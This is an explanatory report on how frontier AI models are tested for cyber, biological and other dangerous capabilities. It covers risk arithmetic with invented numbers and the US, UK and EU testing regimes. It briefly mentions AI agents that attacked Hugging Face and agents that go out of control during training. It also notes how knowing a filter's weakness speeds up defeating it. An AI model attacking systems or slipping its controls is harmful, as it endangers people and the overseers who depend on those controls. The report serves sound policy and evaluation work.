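A pass-or-fail score is easy to check, but a model that nearly finished a task gets the same score as one that did nothing. AISI's ten-point scale for virus instructions captures more of this difference but depends more on the graders' judgement. An AI model can do the grading cheaply, but any change to that model makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones, so Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks graded this way. Every score also has a margin of error, which matters most when the result is close to a threshold.

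Developers' thresholds differ in what they measure as well as in how high they are set. Anterola and colleagues compare two for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model can do certain things, such as automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, regardless of what attackers could do before. The same model may therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can test whether a model crosses a capability threshold like OpenAI's, but that threshold does not depend on who will get the model. An expected-harm threshold like Google DeepMind's is closer to what people care about, but applying it requires an estimate of every step between the model and the damage.

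### Whether the test measures the danger

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, describe four stages from that tradition. Researchers contextualise a broad concept, systematise it by defining it explicitly and breaking it into parts, operationalise it by devising ways to score it, and apply those methods to data. In the utility example, specifying the harm, the threat model and the steps systematises the concept, and choosing the task and the score operationalises it.

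Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from a broad concept to a test, with little or no explicit definition of the concept in between. This hides disagreements. Two officials may both ask for a test of "dangerous cyber capability", one meaning ransomware and the other espionage, and neither will notice until the results arrive. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a written definition also lets more people take part. An engineer from the power company may know nothing about benchmarks but can say at once that the list of steps omits the manual override.

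Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. A test can give consistent results without it. Truong and colleagues cite toxicity measurements of text that neglected dialect and cultural context and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, lists policy without solid evidence as one possible result of a weak link between a test's task and the concept it is meant to measure.

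*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. Convergent validity means that several tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities don't. If three tests of network intrusion put ten models in nearly the same order, this suggests that they measure something in common. If a mathematics exam produces the same order too, the intrusion tests may just be measuring general ability. The top model might still be dangerous, because a generally capable model may also be good at intrusion, but the evaluator has learned little that the mathematics exam didn't already show. The checks also don't catch a flaw that all the tests share, such as the absence of defenders.

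Validity also depends on whether the claim concerns the model, its users or society. A test of the model alone shows what the model can do. To find out what people can do with it, evaluators have to watch people use it, because users misunderstand some good answers and believe some bad ones. Claims about society need data from outside the laboratory, such as the number of blackouts that attackers cause in a year, and those data also reflect the work of police and repair crews. Evidence about users and society takes longer to collect and costs more, so evaluators may be tempted to test only the model and draw conclusions about society. Harms that build up through many small effects may have no clear sequence of steps to test, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for such harms.

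### How tests miss their target

Evaluators often test what is easy to test. Scale AI has an interest in the matter because it sells evaluations, but *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) rightly argues that general benchmarks measure how powerful a model is, not whether it can help someone attack a power grid. Specialised benchmarks have gaps too. For their cyber study, Murray and colleagues considered 24 and used two, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Neither tests the ability to deceive people, so the researchers had to infer how useful a model is for phishing from how well it handles code. The largest increase in risk they estimated from the AI of the time was for phishing by amateurs, so that estimate rests on some of their least relevant evidence.

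Evaluators can report such gaps even when they can't fill them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers track important risks even if they cannot yet measure them. A results table that lists deceiving staff as "not tested" is more useful to a minister than one that leaves it out.

Another common mistake is to treat a test of knowledge as a measure of practical skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a March 2026 trial that compared novices who had access to several frontier models with novices who had only internet search. The comparison was sound, but the tasks tested knowledge of biosecurity. Someone who can explain why a cell culture died may still be unable to keep one alive. Knowledge tests are better for ruling a danger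 out, because a high score shows only that a laboratory trial is worth running. If a model can't answer basic questions about a subject even after thorough elicitation, it probably can't teach a beginner to do the work, and the evaluator can skip that expensive trial.

Evaluators also sometimes leave out the comparison with existing tools, so they can't tell how much uplift the model provides. Those who include it still have to choose a baseline. Suppose an attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time without AI, and three successive models raise this to 5, 7 and 9 per cent. Each model adds only two percentage points, so each developer can truthfully say that its product changed little, even though the risk is now three times what it was without AI. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by ruling out comparisons with rival models. Murray and colleagues use a baseline with little or no AI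 use, which captures the whole increase but will be harder to estimate as attacks without AI become rare.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The figures in this table are invented. Each is the chance that the gang completes a step if it has completed all the earlier ones.

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Study the utility | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get into the office network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
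| Cross into the control system | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shut down the equipment | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keep the power off for days | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Whole attack** | **0.032** | **0.065** |

The gang has to complete every step, so the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the five steps' probabilities: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0324, or about 3.2 per cent. A model that doubles the chance of crossing into the control system also doubles the attack's chance of success, to about 6.5 per cent. If gangs make 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.65 to 1.3.

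These are averages over many imagined years. The chance of at least one blackout in a given year rises from 48 to 74 per cent, which is less than double, because some of the extra successes fall in years that would have had a blackout anyway. The expected damage is the expected number of successes multiplied by the cost of each. At $400 million per blackout, it rises from $259 million to $518 million a year.

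Now suppose that the engineers can always switch to manual operation and restore power within an hour. The chance of keeping the power off for days is then zero, and so is the chance of the whole attack, with or without the model. A test of network intrusion would still show the same improvement, although it no longer affects the harm. But if a later model gave gangs a 40 per cent chance of disabling the manual controls, the chance of the whole attack would rise from zero to 6.5 per cent, and the earlier improvement would account for half of that.

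A model can also help without making anyone more skilful. It could do so much of the routine work that gangs make 100 attempts a year instead of 20, while every chance in the table stays the same. Expected successes would then rise to 3.2 a year, about two and a half times as many as the more skilful gangs achieve in 20 attempts. A test that measures success per attempt would show no change.

Attackers can often try more than one route, which requires a different formula. Suppose a gang can get into the office network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each method has an independent 0.3 chance of working. If the gang tries both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51. If a model raises the chance of deceiving an employee to 0.8, the total becomes 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86. An evaluator who tested only software flaws would miss this increase.

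Multiplying the success rates of the steps can give the wrong overall rate if evaluators test each step on a new group of people. Suppose half of all gangs can complete two steps and the rest can complete neither. Half of the gangs then complete both, but an evaluator who tests the steps on separate groups gets 0.5 for each and multiplies them to get 0.25. Evaluators should instead measure what share of those who completed one step went on to complete the next.

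### Estimates for real attacks

Murray and colleagues apply this kind of arithmetic to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. They start with estimates for a world without AI, based on crime statistics, past cases and expert review.

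They then ask experts how AI changes each figure. A typical question is how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop a certain type of malware, given the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. The answers link benchmark scores to the risk calculation, so a new model's score produces a new estimate without another round of questions. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss their answers as a group and revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each range and combines the values, which produces a range of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

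The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The researchers think those two estimates fell partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the estimators gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. A real fall in risk seems unlikely, since skilled attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them.

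The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario. The estimators expected a lack of infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police to limit attempts. The calculation shows that more attempts can matter more than more skill, but these estimates don't suggest that they usually do.

For most scenarios, however, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each. The AI also estimated that scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans'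 estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the AI's. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Anterola and colleagues also account for how a developer releases a model. They multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and lower if the developer restricts access. The factor can be higher than 1 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. These factors and the other cyber inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

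### Guesses that someone can check

A sceptic could reasonably call this guesswork. One of the nine experts gave a figure one third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same answers for easy and hard tasks. Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors. Someone who overestimates each of five small probabilities by 50% will get a product more than seven times too high.

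Murray and colleagues reply that verbal assessments are harder to prove wrong than numerical ones. Almost any outcome is consistent with an assessor's claim that a model "significantly" increases the risk of cyberattacks. But if the assessor predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay the same, something in the analysis needs correcting.

Explicit numbers also let a reviewer object to a particular step. Murray and colleagues tested this by falsifying three of twelve baseline estimates and the reasons given for them, then sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. The experiment was tiny, with only one expert, but it suggests that someone who knows the field can recognise a bad estimate.

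Checking the totals against events is much harder. The $500 billion estimate for cybercrime has a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so real losses could double without anyone being sure of it. Even a clear rise would have several possible causes, because attackers, defenders and AI models all change at the same time. Murray and colleagues hope to predict the results of uplift trials. That would be a clearer check, but only of the parts of the calculation that a trial can reproduce.

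Forecasts of rare catastrophes are especially hard to check against events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, if current trends continue. If all 18 probabilities were exactly 10 per cent and the risks were independent, there would be a 15 per cent chance of five years without any catastrophe, so such a period would be only mild evidence against the experts. The risks surely overlap, which makes that evidence weaker still. Governments also have to decide about today's models long before the five years are over.

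For now, such numbers are more useful for comparing steps than for setting limits. If an analysis shows that help with one step matters five times as much as help with another, evaluators know what to test next, even if both estimates are too high. A law that blocked any model with an expected damage above $1 billion a year would need an accurate total. Two groups of estimators can differ tenfold, so whether a model is legal could depend on which group made the estimate.

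### Zones instead of probabilities

Evaluators can avoid probabilities altogether. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each danger by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For the utility, the environment includes whether the model can only answer questions or can also act on a network. The threat source could be a criminal gang or the model itself, and the enabling capability is skill at breaking into computer systems. The combination matters because a skilled model is less dangerous without network access than in the utility's control room.

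This analysis produces two kinds of limit. A red line is an outcome that the laboratory considers unacceptable, and a yellow line is a specific threat scenario that could lead to one. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and can be released routinely with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Development or release of models in the red zone should stop until the risk is lower.

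Of the 18 models the laboratory tested up to July 2025, none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said they would need detailed threat modelling to assess this further. They assigned no zone for collusion between AI agents, because a model's capability alone isn't enough to assess that risk.

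Zones are easier to act on than a range of annual losses, and they don't imply more precision than the tests can give. But a reader can't tell whether a yellow model is barely over the line or close to red, or whether yellow for persuasion is as serious as yellow for cyberattacks. Deciding where each line goes still involves a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody writes down a number. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026 update) has more complex cyberattack scenarios. It covers five areas but leaves out biological and chemical risks, where the 2025 results were least certain.

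## Who may test, with what access, and who sees the results

Anyone can test a released model through its developer's website, but only with the safeguards on and only once attackers can use it too. Earlier or deeper access requires the developer's agreement or a law that compels the developer to give access. That agreement or law often also determines who sees the results.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

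Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a testing process. The Defense Department acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. NIST, the parent of CAISI, is only one of the bodies they must consult. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process works as follows:

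1. The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA's director decides when a model is capable enough to be a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
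4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Developers don't have to take part. If they do, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to some banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

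The government may need the model even earlier, because it presumably has to run its benchmarks on a model to decide whether it is covered. The order sets no time limit for that. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out.

Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but it is little time to recruit volunteers for an uplift trial or design a test for an unexpected capability. AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to prepare. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps in the process: a review that is too short, criteria that are too narrow, and major developers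 who decline to take part.

The section ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any requirement to obtain a licence or other advance permission to develop or release an AI model.

### How voluntary the process is

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing the government for documents, describes the episode in its court filing, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The government then let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it chose them. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

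Next, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model to only a small group of partners that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an 8 July report by the news site Axios that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. No company has to ask for permission, but after what happened to Anthropic, few would dare refuse a request. Conner calls this a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer, but strictly speaking it isn't, because the disclaimer applies only to Section 3 and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could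 therefore restrict Anthropic's models under export law without relying on the order, so the word "voluntary" does not guarantee that the government won't stop a release.

There is also a case for what the government did. Conner's organisation, which is highly critical of the administration, accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks. It is less clear whether the government knew enough to make these decisions. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said nobody had done the preparation or hired the experts, and that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

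### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework met its 1 August deadline and provides for tests of whether a model can be used for hacking. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

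Some companies have seen the framework, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. That may be because the framework doesn't apply to them. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as covering certain models whose developers keep the code private. If so, a company could give away a model with strong hacking skills without review under the framework, even though nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

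Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Two weeks later the government had released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials who were involved. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There was still no sign of a published text in early December.

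Conner returned to the subject in October for Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Conner (2026) raises unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. Britain has a particular interest in the last question.

### What CAISI receives

CAISI tests models under separate agreements that predate the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. This matters because testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, requires secret questions and answers.

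Besides a model with its safeguards removed, testers can use non-public tools and details of how the safeguards work. The AI Security Institute, which worked with CAISI on the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI, says the two companies also provided these. A tester who already knows that a filter checks only the user's questions, and not the model's answers, can start working on that weakness immediately, while an attacker might need weeks to discover it by trial and error.

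Giving testers more access also creates more risk, because someone might steal the model from them, or their notes on how to defeat its safeguards. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, uses an "access–risk matrix" to consider access and risk together. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems full of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. These risks are a good reason to limit testing to a few testers with strong security, but not to rule it out.

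CAISI used to publish reports on the models it tested. On 17 June, Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing them. She was relaying news coverage from the days after the order, not an official document, so her article can't establish who made the request or why. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, which is consistent with her account.

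The center has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, adds that three of the center's senior officials were to move there. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

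The center still publishes guidance for companies. In October, it and the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The public can't learn from this guidance what a particular model can do.

### Britain and the European Union

AISI also depends on the developers' consent. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, and Anthropic's reasons remained unconfirmed. Washington may have asked American companies to withhold models from foreign governments. Outsiders can't check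 this against the American framework because they can't read it.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI has continued to provide access since then, including to the pre-release model that solved Zero Energy. But a government that relies on companies' goodwill can't easily complain when one withholds access, and it may be unable to test the model that worries it most.

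AISI publishes many of its findings but not a full list of what it tests. In January an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if AISI says nothing about a new model, the public can't tell whether it found no problem, found one and kept it secret, or never received the model. In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

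The EU has legal powers that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk or, if the provider's documents are insufficient, to check whether the model complies. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

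These powers don't give the AI Office a fixed period to test each model before release, so a developer can launch in Europe before the Office has finished, or even started, a test. Under the American process, the government can get early access to a model, but the company can officially refuse. The AI Office can require access, but may not get it until the model is already on sale.

### Testers whom the companies choose

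In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match a pledge by Anthropic to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the evaluators can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and early versions of models, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

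The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they get less access than employees do. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

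Government testers could copy the rule on explaining removals, because readers are better off knowing that something is missing, and roughly how much it matters, than getting a summary that doesn't mention the removal.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments come from the voluntary accord that technology companies signed with President Trump in September.

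| Arrangement | Who tests | When | What the developer hands over | Compulsory? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Access to the model; terms unpublished | Officially not | Neither the framework nor the benchmarks |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Before and after release | Models, some with reduced safeguards | No | Guidance; reports on models have stopped |
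| AISI | AISI | Often before release | Models, sometimes with details of safeguards | No | Selected findings |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or its experts | No fixed period before release | Access to the model, including source code | Yes | No duty to publish results |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four outside organisations | During training and internal use | Early versions, code, data and interviews, as needed | No | For Apollo, two reports, subject to redaction |

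### What the American bills would change

Senator Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA 21 days of access to a frontier model. The executive order allows up to 30 days, but developers can refuse, so the shorter mandatory period may be more useful. Like the order, the bill would assign cyber testing to an intelligence agency.

The FRONTIER Act would instead use licensed independent verifiers. Private organisations can usually hire specialists faster than a government can and pay them more, and if there were several verifiers, one might catch what another missed. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient ones will get more work, a problem familiar from financial auditing. Licensing helps only if the government is willing to revoke licences and has staff who can recognise a bad evaluation.

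S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would set up a compulsory programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and could not deploy an advanced system without complying. Fines would start at $1 million a day. The department is a plausible choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and has secure buildings, powerful computers and scientists with security clearances. Its expertise in other harms on the bill's list, such as the erosion of civil liberties, is less obvious.

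### Secret or public benchmarks

The best reason to keep a benchmark secret is that publishing it could help attackers. A realistic hacking test may contain unrepaired flaws in real software. The choice of tasks could also show an adversary which attacks the American government can and can't detect, a point that even Hickok accepts. Developers might also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or not, and a high score would then mean little.

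Hickok objects that outsiders cannot know what the threshold is, how the NSA chose it or whether the agency applies it consistently. Even people who built a model may not learn how it scored, because they lack a security clearance. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the criteria are at least partly public and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records.

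The comparison is limited because a published hacking task might show people how to carry out an attack, whereas a car doesn't become more dangerous when its maker learns how the crash test works. Schools deal with a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of skill it tests, how often it changes the tasks, how it sets the threshold and how a developer can challenge a result. It could keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold too, since a developer that knew the threshold might tune a model to score just below it.

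The security argument for withholding the framework is much weaker. Protect Democracy is asking for the text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the benchmarks or the thresholds. It's hard to see how this would help someone break into a power station, except that an attacker might use the names of participating utilities to work out which are well defended. The government could remove those names and publish the rest.

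Secrecy also makes it harder for other testers to do their jobs. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They published a detailed account within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that the people working to prevent another such attack can't tell whether the government's review tests for it. They may be duplicating the government's work or leaving a gap they assume the government has filled.

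### Voluntary or compulsory access

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that CAISI completed dozens of evaluations although Congress had passed no law on testing. A company that cooperates by choice may explain how its model works, while one under orders may disclose only the minimum and involve its lawyers. Statutory rules can also become outdated before the next model appears. The executive order gives the administration's broader reason, a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on the release and export of models could slow innovation and shift sales to Chinese rivals.

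The argument for compulsory testing is that the companies most likely to refuse may be the ones that most need it. A developer with weak safeguards has more to lose from an inspection than a careful developer does. Voluntary access can also disappear when a company is in a hurry or in a dispute with the government. Britain experienced this when Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, whatever the reason.

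The events of June add an argument for compulsion that companies might accept. OpenAI complied with the government's request over GPT-5.6 but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". A law could give companies protections they now lack, such as a deadline, written reasons and an appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

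The president could not make the process compulsory just by issuing another order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a permit system with no plausible basis in statute would quickly fail in court. Export controls have a statutory basis, which is probably why the administration used them, but Congress did not design them to decide whether a chatbot is safe to release in the United States.

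NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order, despite its disclaimer, builds a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, which is what a workable compulsory system would need most. Opponents of licensing have noticed this too, and one critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls the order a mistake for that reason.

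A compulsory review would need an end date, and Tech Policy Press proposes letting a developer release its model if the government hasn't decided in time. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. It would also let a dangerous model through if the testers were short of staff or the developer handed over a version that didn't work. The review period should therefore start only when the testers have a working model and the information they need, and the government should be able to extend it once, for stated reasons.

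### An intelligence agency or a civilian body

The NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks, because it studies them and does similar work itself. It can test a model against real methods of attack that no civilian laboratory has seen. Its staff already have clearances and secure computers. CAISI, with its small budget, can't match this on its own. The NSA is a strong candidate to test a model if the only question is whether the model would help a hostile state attack American networks.

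The NSA is a weaker candidate for almost everything else. It has no special expertise in pathogens or in how a model might manipulate voters. It also has a conflict of interest in cyber testing, because it spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If a model finds a new flaw in widely used software, the agency has to choose between having the flaw repaired and using it. Hickok adds that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, which matters to an administration that wants to export American AI.

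Putting an intelligence agency in charge also affects what people discuss. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how treating access to AI as a security matter takes it out of ordinary politics, where debate, disclosure and oversight are expected. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

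Britain has tried to get the advantages of both by staffing a civilian institute partly from the intelligence agencies. The MPs who waited almost two months for a confirmed meeting might object that a civilian body isn't necessarily open. Still, AISI has published results on some of the most capable models, including their hacking skills, without revealing its tests, so it is hard to argue that security requires keeping results secret.

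In the United States, the sensible division would have the NSA supply secret knowledge about attacks and a properly funded civilian body run the programme, test for other dangers and publish what it can. The October guidance on runaway agents suggests the agencies can work together this way. It's unclear whether CAISI could take on the civilian role now. Two of its directors left in 2026, one fired within days of being hired, and its senior staff were due to move to the White House.

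### One body or two

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide whether a model meets it, and objects to this double role. The director must consult other officials, but nobody outside the government checks the result.

If the NSA's benchmark concentrated on office software and neglected the equipment that runs power stations, a model exceptionally good at attacking power stations would score poorly, and the NSA would conclude that the model wasn't covered. People who didn't design the benchmark are best placed to notice such a gap. A body that both sets the standard and decides individual cases could also adjust the standard to suit a company it likes, and no outsider would know.

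The argument for a single body is that it's quicker and clearly responsible if a dangerous model gets through. With a 30-day limit, getting a second opinion leaves less time for testing. Experts who understand both AI and classified hacking methods are also scarce, and the people who built a benchmark know best when a strange score comes from a fault in the test.

Liu's proposal would avoid most of the delay. The Defense Department would appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

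The research centres would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the government, since they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch a technical error, but they might be slower to tell their main customer that it was favouring a particular company. A civilian agency or Congress's own auditors would be better placed to do that, provided they could see the classified results.

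Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This may be the easiest improvement to make, because it wouldn't reveal any test questions. At present a regional hospital can't find out how to qualify, or why a competitor did. The Center for American Progress gives a more alarming hypothetical example, in which the government secretly gives one political party early access to the best models before an election and refuses it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the current rules the public would have no way of knowing if it did.

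## Testing for attacks: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear

Testers with access to a model can ask it questions, set it isolated tasks, let it work through a long simulated operation, or watch people use it. These methods are listed in order of increasing cost and realism.

A program can ask a model hundreds of questions and mark the answers. To interpret the model's score, testers need people's scores on the same questions. On AISI's question sets, people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. A model that gets half the answers wrong would still outscore these experts in both subjects.

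Isolated tasks require the model to carry out a piece of work. Cybersecurity testers mostly use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Biology testers might ask the model to write a laboratory procedure or work out why an experiment failed. These tasks are still fairly cheap to run, but they leave out much of what a real attack involves. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved beyond public capture-the-flag challenges because they were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use.

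A cyber range is a computer network built for practice attacks. To attack one, a model has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its mistakes over many hours. Ranges are the best available test of whether a model can carry out an attack alone, but an uplift trial is needed to measure how much it would help a human attacker.

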